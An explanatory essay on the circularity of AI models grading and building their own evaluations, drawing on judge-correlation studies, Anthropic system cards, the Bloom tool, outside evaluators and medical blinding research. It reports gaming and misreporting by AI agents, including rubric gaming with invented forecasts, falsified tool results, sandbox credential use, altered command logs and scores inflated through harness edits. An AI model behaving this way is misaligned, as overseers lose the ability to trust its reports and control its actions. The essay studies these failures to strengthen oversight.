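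If two judges each err on 10% of cases, the correlation formula for undetected failures implies that both would err on about 4.8% of cases at a correlation of 0.42, about 1.6% at 0.07, and 1% with no correlation. Adding a weaker but more independent judge can therefore help, but that judge also adds its own errors, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the more independent panel did not always produce the most accurate majority vote. The pattern also varied with the task. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, Gemini judges had about as many errors in common as open-weight judges did.

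The average correlation between pairs of models can also hide questions that every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model in a group of 15 leading models failed the same 16 of 480 questions (3.3%). That is far more than expected from the average correlation, and the gap remained when the group had only one model per company. Choosing among the models' answers can't help with those questions, because none of the answers is right.

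*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

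Models' forecasting errors can also be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from earlier research, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference. Forecasters also tend to be wrong together when something surprising happens, even if they reasoned independently.

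The multiple-choice results call for similar caution because the 33.3% chance rate for Helm, like CAPA, assumes that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option. If most models pick the same misleading option, they will agree without having anything unusual in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement also depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general, so it compares each pair's answers with other models' answers to the same question.

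For a developer choosing a grader, though, the reason the grader and subject make the same mistake matters less than the result. A grader misled by the same wrong option as the subject will accept that answer, whether the cause is shared training data or a difficult question.

### Fixed reference points and an outside judge

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system called Double Ratchet in which both an agent and its grader change over time. The agent writes "skills", short instructions saved for later tasks, and the grader marks which of the agent's attempts failed. The grader combines small checks, such as whether a program crashes or a database query omits a necessary step. Most of these checks are ordinary code, which Zhang and colleagues expect to fail differently from the language model that did the work.

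The system selects its checks partly by how well they agree with verdicts on ten examples that have reference answers. The researchers measure the results on a separate locked set that the grader never sees. For a report-writing task with no reliable automatic score, they added an outside judge, Claude Opus 4.8. It compared the agent's final reports with those the agent wrote before training, with each pair presented in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed.

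Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same agent made with real tests or, for the reports, with the best available scoring rubric. There were only three runs per task and 40 to 48 test items, so the figures above 100% don't show that Double Ratchet was better than real tests.

The grader needed its ten reference examples. When the researchers removed the rules that tied it to them, the grader for the reports ended up passing 94% to 100% of what it graded in all three runs, while scoring perfectly on its own measure of success. The agent still improved as much on the locked set, apparently because practice helped even without useful grading. A developer who looked only at the agent's rising score would not have known that the grader had stopped working.

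The outside judge found a different problem. The scoring rubric rewarded reports for tagging the evidence behind each figure, and the agent learned to write the tag in place of the figure. About 30% of the tags had no number beside them, and some reports contained invented forecasts. The rubric score rose by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge preferred the old reports in 88% of comparisons that had a winner.

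The researchers added one check for missing numbers and rewrote the feedback to the agent. The share of tags without a number fell to about 1%, but the judge's verdict hardly changed. Its explanations criticized the tags themselves, although the task required them. The researchers then explained the format in the judge's instructions and had it compare the same reports again. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new reports, excluding ties.

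| Reports | Original instructions | Instructions explaining the format |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The second column suggests that the repair did improve the reports, but it also shows that the original 88% exaggerated the damage. When the judge interpreted the format correctly, it rated the new reports about as good as the old ones even before the repair. The judge had found a real fault, but much of its low rating came from misreading the format. The researchers changed its instructions only after seeing an unfavourable result, so the 77% would be more convincing if another judge or human readers confirmed it.

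Simple checks also became less useful as the agent's mistakes became less obvious. In the database task, many early queries didn't run, and the grader agreed with the true results 85% of the time. After the researchers gave the agent a better description of the database, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong values, and agreement fell to 50%.

*How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how a judge can pass so many bad attempts that the agent stops discarding harmful skills. The agent's overall results can stay steady, which hides the problem. The paper proposes testing the judge on deliberately planted faults before deployment, but this reveals an error the judge shares with the agent only if the planted faults resemble the agent's own mistakes.

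Double Ratchet has a similar limitation. The agent and all the models that helped train it were Claude Opus 4.7, and the outside judge was a newer Claude model. The code and database tasks had tests and stored results that could expose a mistake common to both models, but another Claude model did the final check on the quality of the reports.

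## Developers that use a model to build and run its own evaluation

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that staff used the model extensively, through the coding agent Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. That work can involve the harness, the logs and the graders. People still made the release decision, after an internal team reviewed and criticised the report on the model's capabilities.

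Anthropic said it worried that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures it. It judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic said it was developing mitigations but did not name any in the passage.

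### Whether finding nothing is reassuring

Anthropic's search for misaligned goals was itself an evaluation, so the model's work on the infrastructure could have affected it.

Suppose a developer puts the chance of such goals at 5%, and its search would detect them 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing then lowers the chance to about 1%. But if a misaligned model that had worked on the search tools could cut the detection rate to 20%, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 4%. If a further test that the model could not influence also found nothing, the chance would fall to about 2%, even if that test detects such goals only half the time.

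Anthropic's confidence in its training methods does not depend on the tests of Opus 4.6, but it presumably does depend on tests of earlier models. If those tests had the same blind spot, both reasons would be weaker than they look.

Some of the evidence was much more independent than the rest. The passage doesn't specify which tools Opus 4.6 worked on, so the last column below shows only where a fault could have entered.

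| Evidence | Who produced it | Exposure to the model's work on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests by AISI and Andon Labs | Outside organisations | Low, if they used their own software |
| Feedback from pilot use | People using the model | Low, but users mostly notice obvious problems |
| Manual reading of hundreds or thousands of transcripts | Anthropic's experts | Medium, because software selects and stores the transcripts |
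| Study of the model's internal computations | Anthropic's researchers | Medium, because the analysis tools are also software |
| Automated audits and screening | Software and language models | High |

In one outside test reported in the card, the security company Gray Swan measured how often malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages could hijack Opus 4.6. With 100 attempts, attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time when the model used extended reasoning and 14.8% when it did not. Anthropic saw no such pattern in its other tests of these attacks, and the difference may be chance, because the benchmark has only 19 scenarios. Anthropic couldn't look for the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's outputs. This lack of access also meant that Anthropic couldn't use Opus 4.6 to build or run the test.

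Anthropic answers the circularity more directly in its sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed. The report argues that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such an assessment. If that is right, the model could not have spoiled the search on purpose. The system card gives some reason for caution, since Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. METR used the system card as well as its own measurements, so its review was only partly independent of Anthropic's tests.

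### Errors that need no motive

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern goals, but an ordinary coding error can raise a model's score without any goal behind it. Suppose a harness crashes on very long answers and a developer asks the model to fix it. The model stops the crashes by making the harness skip those answers. If long answers come mostly from tasks the model fails, its score goes up. A reviewer in a hurry sees that the error message is gone and approves the change.

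Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that failed or returned something unexpected. An evaluation should catch this misbehaviour, but if the model also did it while debugging the evaluation, a broken probe could appear to give a normal result. The evaluator and the subject would then share a failure that doesn't require the model to have a long-term goal. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened.

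A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and a working routine. In one automated test of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. A bug that weakened the scaffold would make the model look less capable than it is, so a test for dangerous capabilities would understate the risk.

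Anthropic found some errors after the release, when a better cheating detector flagged three more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and eleven on a multi-agent version of it. Anthropic marked the three as wrong. It reran the eleven with the leaked answers blocked, and eight of those were still correct. Each score fell by only 0.24 percentage points, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the errors to the model's edits.

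### Later models and their outside testers

Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review the alignment report for Claude Opus 4.7. It wrote in a published comment that staff had worked under real time pressure and that some questions remained unexplained. A second model can evidently identify such limitations, but it may miss the same problems as the subject because the two are related.

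*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a close reading of the next model's card, makes this objection to the whole assessment. It praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It concludes that Opus 4.8 may well be safe, but that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant.

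Anthropic used more outside testing for its autumn releases. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR's test results were consistent with Anthropic's low rating of the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to unplanned incidents during cybersecurity evaluations; its planned assessments had supported the lower rating.

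AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

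Outside tests address part of the risk that Anthropic described in February, whether or not it meant them as the mitigations it promised. They don't fix a faulty edit to Anthropic's own harness, but if their results differed from Anthropic's, someone might look for the error.

### Bloom, an evaluation that a model writes and grades

Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom uses a model to do nearly all the work of building and running an evaluation. A researcher writes a "seed" file that describes the behaviour to measure (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The file also specifies which models to use and can include example transcripts. Bloom then runs the evaluation in four stages.

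| Stage | What the evaluator model does | Steps of the evaluation it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads the description and examples and works out what to look for | Preparing the probes |
| Ideation | Writes scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour | Writing the probes |
| Rollout | Starts each conversation, then plays the user and simulates any tools | Launching, environment |
| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10, then writes a report on the whole set | Grading, interpreting |

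A researcher can pick a different model for each of the four stages, but Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 for all of them in the published benchmarks, which covered 16 models from several developers. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. In a case study of whether models favour themselves, Opus 4.1 was both the evaluator and one of the Claude models tested.

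To check the judge, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the transcripts in the same order. Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, the two highest results among the models tried. Gupta and colleagues say this is probably partly because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes.

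These are good results from a small sample. With 40 transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be from about 0.7 to a little over 0.9. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts each, so the judge could be poor on one behaviour without much effect on the overall correlation. A judge that scored everything two points too low would still have a perfect rank correlation, but far fewer conversations would reach 7. The researchers checked for this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Agreement was best for low and high scores, and they found no systematic error in the few large disagreements.

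To check the whole pipeline, the researchers also instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user, and compared each with an ordinary version of the same model. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

The check is strong evidence that Bloom can find a behaviour someone has described. But the seed contained the exact description the researchers had used to instruct the odd model, so the evaluator had been told what to look for. The check can't show how Bloom would do on a fault that nobody has described, or one that the evaluator misinterprets in the same way as the subject.

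An evaluator from another company doesn't necessarily do better. One of the odd models grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its average score was about six points higher than the ordinary model's when Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but only one point higher when GPT-5 ran them. A developer who switched to GPT-5 to avoid shared errors would have nearly missed the difference between the two models.

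Gupta and colleagues don't recommend Bloom for checking objective facts, such as whether code works or a task is finished, because the judge may not be capable enough. Models also seem to be weak at deciding what is worth testing, though with Bloom a person chooses the behaviour. METR had models design new evaluations for its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

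### Rating the model's share of research

Anthropic has also used its models to rate their own contribution to its work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings.

No answer key exists for who led a piece of work. If the rater always overstates Claude's role by the same amount, both figures are too high but the rise is still real. If the rater gave Claude more credit for the same work in August than in February, part of the rise could come from the rater.

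METR has since studied a related question, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, using interviews and internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models. It estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 bases its risk rating partly on internal measures that show no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. When the speedup is this close to twofold, a small bias can change the conclusion. For example, a measure that reads 10% too low would give 1.9 when the true value was 2.1.

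Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card at length, argues that given METR's estimate, Anthropic can't confidently place Mythos 5.2 below its threshold for automated research. The estimate was for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability. METR had already differed from Anthropic on a similar point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

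Outsiders can't check much of METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

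### Volume, speed and scarce staff

Developers can't realistically read every transcript by hand. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 16,700 hours to read 100,000 of them, or around nine years of full-time work. Writing evaluations by hand also takes researchers a lot of time, which is why Gupta and colleagues made Bloom. They produced its four benchmarks in a few days.

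Mowshowitz thinks developers rely too much on models to evaluate themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he writes that most of the system card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, even when people had noticed something strange. Anthropic reports hundreds of hours of expert work, but both descriptions can be true, because 500 hours spread over 100,000 transcripts is 18 seconds per transcript.

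Mowshowitz also objects to the schedule. Anthropic was releasing models every month or two, and outside testers got only days with each. By September the gap between releases was sometimes shorter, with the cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 coming out three weeks apart. He expects he would have accepted the release of Opus 4.6 after proper testing, and he doesn't claim the model was dangerous.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity in its February disclosure and then largely dismissed it. Both that essay and the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, credit Anthropic with publishing more than most companies do. Wildeford adds that transparency can't replace oversight, and wants independent evaluators with real authority.

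Scarce staff time is a good reason to let a model do most of the reading, but a weak reason to leave its verdicts unchecked, since people can read a random sample of 300 transcripts in about 50 hours. If they find no misbehaviour that the model missed, they can be about 95% confident that it missed misbehaviour in fewer than 1% of all transcripts. A set of 100,000 could still contain nearly 1,000 misses, so a clean sample provides little evidence about rare and serious behaviour.

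### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. They could watch models during training, question staff and report incidents. The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

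METR followed in October. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
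| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and can only require narrowly defined redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

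Anthropic's funding and choice of evaluators raise further doubts. One condition in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that an evaluator hold no equity in the company it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of embedded evaluators in September, but by mid-October OpenAI had not presented its own plan.

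An outside evaluator with secure funding and freedom to publish can still repeat the developer's errors if it uses the same model. A Claude-based grader will tend to miss the same things whether Anthropic or an outside organisation runs it. The evaluator can also be misled by faulty data. If the model edited a harness in a way that dropped the long answers, they would be missing from the logs even if the evaluator had full access.

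An embedded evaluator can ask engineers who changed the harness, why, and whether anyone read the change before approving it. Their answers are evidence not written by the model. The evaluator can also have its own staff grade a random sample before they see Claude's verdicts. If the logs are complete, this would reveal errors that Claude makes as both subject and grader.

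## What human-subject testing does about the same problem

Grading transcripts before seeing the model's verdicts is a form of what medical researchers call blinding. Medicine also has self-run evaluations, because patients at home often have to do part of the measuring themselves. Researchers have measured how this goes wrong, and some of their remedies would also work for AI systems.

### Pain diaries with a hidden sensor

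People recall last week's pain badly, so researchers often ask patients to record it in a diary as they feel it. *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries* (Stone, Shiffman and colleagues, 2002) tested whether patients with chronic pain made their entries on time. They had to make three entries a day at set times for 21 days. Some used a paper diary in a binder with a hidden sensor that recorded when the binder was open. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

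The patients with paper diaries handed in cards for 90% of the scheduled times, each marked as filled in within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. The sensor records supported only 11%. The average patient therefore claimed about 57 of the 63 scheduled entries but made only about 7 on time. *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), another report of the study, adds that the binder stayed shut on 32% of days, yet patients handed in more than 90% of the entries for those days.

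Many patients had filled in a batch of cards at once and written down the times they should have done it. Widening the window to 90 minutes raised the true rate to just 20%, according to the trade magazine PharmaVoice, so slightly late entries explain only a little of the gap. An analyst who had only the cards would have seen an almost complete diary. These false entries are worse than the missing probes in the earlier calculation, which at least showed that something had gone wrong.

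Patients with the electronic diary made 94% of their entries on time, so the schedule was not too demanding. But the device also had other features to encourage compliance, so the study can't show how much the time stamps contributed. Three of the five researchers also had roles at invivodata, a company that supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials.

Reminders alone seem to help less. When 27 patients with chronic pain wore watches that sounded at each entry time, they made only 29% of their paper entries within the half-hour window, and the rate fell over the following weeks.

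*Analysis of adherence to peak flow monitoring* (Reddel, Toelle and colleagues, 2002) reports that electronic breathing meters had exposed poor adherence and falsified paper records among people with asthma. *A review of randomized controlled trials* found only one trial that compared adherence with objective data. In that trial, patients with handheld computers kept to the schedule 86% of the time and those with paper diaries 48%, although staff made more reminder calls to the paper group.

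*Electronic versus paper diaries* found that cancer patients completed 79.5% of their paper diaries but only 66.2% of their calls to an automated phone line. The higher rate for paper does not show when patients wrote the entries. Patients may also have skipped calls when they felt worst. They took 40 doses of additional pain medication on the 98 days when they filled in the paper diary but did not call, and only two on the 115 days when they called but left the paper diary blank. However, the two diaries may have recorded medication differently. Time stamps keep patients from inventing entries later, but patients can still skip entries on bad days.

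An electronic diary records the time of each entry automatically, but the patient still rates the pain. The equivalent for the calendar assistant is an outside program that timestamps each answer as it arrives. If the assistant writes the times in its own log, they are no more reliable than the times on the paper cards.

### People who forget that they forget

A questionnaire about forgetfulness asks people to remember the occasions when they forgot something. Many people with Alzheimer's disease are also unaware of their impairment, a condition called anosognosia. *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients* gives a rate of up to 81%, the upper end of the estimates.

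*Differential Patterns of Domain-Specific Cognitive Complaints and Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum* (Cacciamani, Godefroy and colleagues, 2022) compared 591 people's reports about their own memory with reports from someone close to them. Both answered the same questions about how the person's memory had changed over ten years, on a scale from 1 (no decline) to 4 (much worse). The participants also took memory tests, where a higher score is better. Some of the healthy participants had signs of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease.

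| Group | People | Own rating of decline | Partner's rating of decline | Memory test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no amyloid | 211 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Healthy, with amyloid | 118 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 0.98 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 191 | 2.38 | 2.27 | 0.25 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 71 | 2.34 | 3.28 | −0.92 |

The Alzheimer's patients did much worse on the tests than the people with mild impairment, but the two groups rated their own decline about the same. Their partners noticed the difference. Across all four groups, the partners' ratings correlated with the test scores at −0.64, compared with −0.38 for the participants' own ratings.

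A doctor can't correct self-reports by adding a fixed amount, because the error changes direction as the disease progresses. The healthy participants rated their own decline higher than their partners rated it.

Partners can also be unreliable, since anxiety or the strain of caring for someone can affect their answers, as Cacciamani and colleagues point out. Doctors had also used memory complaints, including those from partners, to make the original diagnoses, which gave partners an advantage in distinguishing the groups. The correlation with test scores is less open to this objection. Some researchers nevertheless treat the partner as the standard. *Altered Interplay Among Large-Scale Brain Functional Networks Modulates Multi-Domain Anosognosia* asked patients and informants the same 15 yes-or-no questions and used disagreements to measure the patient's unawareness, so an informant's mistake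 would be counted as unawareness in the patient.

Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, explain how memory loss can keep patients from recognizing it. They argue that many patients can notice a failure when it happens but can't add it to their long-term picture of themselves, so that picture stays out of date. In one study they describe, Alzheimer's patients judged their memory more accurately just after a test than before it, but an hour later their estimates had returned to the earlier level.

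Memory loss is probably not the only cause of unawareness. Lenzoni and colleagues also review evidence that frontal lobe damage makes people worse at monitoring their own performance. A 2018 study by Guerrier, listed in *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum*, found no significant association between unawareness and test performance among 65 people, 30 of whom had Alzheimer's.

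The calendar assistant could hide its own failures in a similar way. Suppose it misses an appointment in the morning, and its owner complains. The assistant acknowledges the mistake, but the next summary leaves out the conversation. When the developer asks that evening how well its memory is working, the assistant has no record of a problem. The developer needs a copy of the conversation stored where the summary can't affect it.

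Some patients know about their impairment but deny it. *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases* describes two people with mild cognitive impairment who both said their memory was normal for their age. One, a 72-year-old man, seemed puzzled that anyone wanted to test him. The other later admitted that she had known about her difficulties but had been too anxious to say so. A memory test could reveal the impairment in both cases. Likewise, a developer can test an agent for a fault directly without first deciding whether the agent is unaware of the fault or concealing it.

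Doctors deal with the problem by collecting several kinds of evidence. According to Cacciamani and colleagues, the current diagnostic criteria for Alzheimer's call for accounts from both the patient and someone who knows the patient. Doctors also test memory directly.

### Assessors who know the treatment

An outside examiner can be biased too, especially one who hopes a treatment works. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured this bias in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not, and both groups judged the same outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

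The researchers compared odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group. Suppose each group has 100 patients and 50 of the control patients fail. If a blinded assessor finds 40 failures in the treatment group, the odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. If an unblinded assessor finds only 30, the odds ratio is 0.43, which is 0.64 times the first and makes the treatment look more effective.

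That was also the average result across the 21 trials, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe it as a 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio. The exaggeration was 22% when they compared risks instead of odds, so the 36% figure doesn't mean that a treatment looked 36% more likely to work.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial. Changing about 3% of the verdicts would have removed the bias in a typical trial. The direction of the errors mattered more than their number. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups, but 35% fewer in the treatment groups.

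A developer can make the same mistake when checking a grader against human labels. Suppose an old model and a new one each pass 80 of 100 probes. The grader wrongly passes one of the old model's failures and six of the new one's, and makes no other errors. It agrees with the human labels 96.5% of the time, but it gives the old model a score of 81 and the new one 86. To find this bias, the developer has to count the grader's errors separately for each model.

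The size of the bias varied greatly between trials, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 36% as a standard correction. Blinding also doesn't seem to matter for every kind of outcome, since an assessor's hopes can do little to affect an objective one such as death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 1.01, or almost no effect, for four analyses that combined subjective and objective outcomes.

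Those analyses compared different trials, while the 2012 study compared assessors within the same trial. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, considers comparisons between trials less reliable because double-blind trials may also have better methods in general. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise reports moderate certainty in the exaggeration found within trials, but low certainty in comparisons between trials.

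Blinding takes little work compared with running a trial. For example, an assessor might judge a photograph of a wound without knowing how the doctor treated it. A developer could remove a model's name from a transcript, but self-attribution bias can remain if the work still appears as the grader's own message.

### How far the comparison holds

A patient's wife can help assess his memory loss because her own memory is unaffected. A second copy of a model, used as the examiner, has the same trained parameters as the subject. If the fault lies in those parameters, using the copy is like asking one Alzheimer's patient to assess another. If the fault comes from a bad summary in one agent's history, however, a fresh copy without that summary may be a good examiner. The developer therefore needs to know where the fault could come from before deciding whether a copy is independent enough.

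Human examiners often share fewer errors with a model than another model would, but they are not fully independent either. In 15 of the 21 trials, the unblinded assessors' results favored the treatment more than the blinded assessors' results did. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same programming mistakes without talking to each other, and doctors with similar training may overlook the same symptom. Mahran argues that human evaluators, like models, are limited by the differences they can perceive, and that checking those limits requires a sharper evaluator with limits of its own.

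AI developers can also keep test conditions the same in ways that doctors can't. A patient may remember the last test, and the disease may progress before the next one. In the blinding study, the two assessments of a patient could differ in timing, procedure, or the assessor's profession. A developer can save an agent's state, including its memory files, and ask that saved copy the same question a hundred times. The developer can also give two graders the same transcript.

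A developer can deliberately damage a copy's memory to see whether the evaluation detects it, which nobody could ethically do to a patient. For the calendar assistant, the developer could take a saved copy and delete several facts from its memory, along with the instruction to run the probes. If the Sunday score stayed the same, the evaluation would have missed the fault it was supposed to measure.

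These advantages depend on saving everything that affects the agent's behaviour. If the original assistant reads a live mailbox and the copy reads an empty one, they may behave differently for reasons unrelated to memory. The copy may also recognise that it is being tested. Complete logs are possible in principle, but some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered the record of their own commands. The diary sensor worked because the patients could not edit its data, and an AI log needs the same protection.

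### When the subject is the best witness

No instrument can measure pain without asking the person who feels it. Hróbjartsson and colleagues write that patients can be seen as "privileged outcome assessors of their own symptoms". A relative may notice that someone has become forgetful, but can only infer how much that person's back hurts. This is why researchers who adopted the electronic diary changed how they collected the ratings but still asked patients for them.

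Patients' reports of their own symptoms can be biased, even though no one is better placed to give them. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its benefits by 0.56 standard deviations compared with patients who did not. On a pain scale with a standard deviation of two points, this would be about 1.1 points. Some of the difference could be real relief, because expecting help can itself reduce pain, and the patients' ratings can't show how much.

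Preferences are similar in that a person usually knows more about what they want than an observer does. But observers can also watch what people choose, which often differs from what people say they would do. Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Current ethical benchmarks leave a trail of breadcrumbs* argues that this gap may be larger in language models, which learn to give answers that graders reward.

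One of the newsletter's examples is a benchmark question from a traveller choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary in Thailand. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek v3 identified this as a common dilemma and assumed the user wanted ethical guidance. Recommending the sanctuary would therefore not show how the model would act if it were booking a whole trip and the elephants were one item on a long list. The newsletter recommends testing models in such realistic tasks. It also warns against relying on analogies with human psychology, and suggests thinking of a model's "values" as habits that depend on context.

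That warning also applies to the case for self-report. People are good witnesses to their own pain because they have access to it that others lack. Researchers have begun to test whether models have any comparable access to themselves.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts. They trained a second model to predict the first one's responses, using examples of the first model's actual behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. They took this as evidence of introspection, meaning self-knowledge that does not come only from training data, because the second model should have done equally well if the first knew about itself only from such examples. The method worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

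*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. The two models may have had different training data or may learn differently, so the second could be worse at predicting the first even if neither can introspect. If a model predicts its own answers correctly 60% of the time and a model from another company predicts them correctly 50% of the time, the gap might only mean that the second model is worse at this kind of prediction. A fairer comparison would use a second model almost identical to the first. If the first still did better, the difference between the models would be a less likely explanation.

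The 2025 paper made comparisons of this kind using questions about grammar and word prediction. It checked whether a model's answers about language matched the probabilities the model gave to words and sentences. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than one would expect from a very similar model's probabilities. This doesn't directly refute the earlier result, because Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect an ordinary model to have that ability without training.

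Researchers still disagree about introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Fornasiere and colleagues reporting that models can recognise noise added to their internal activity, and one by Lederman and Mahowald that calls emergent introspection "content-agnostic". A model that can tell that something has changed, but not what, could still give a useful warning.

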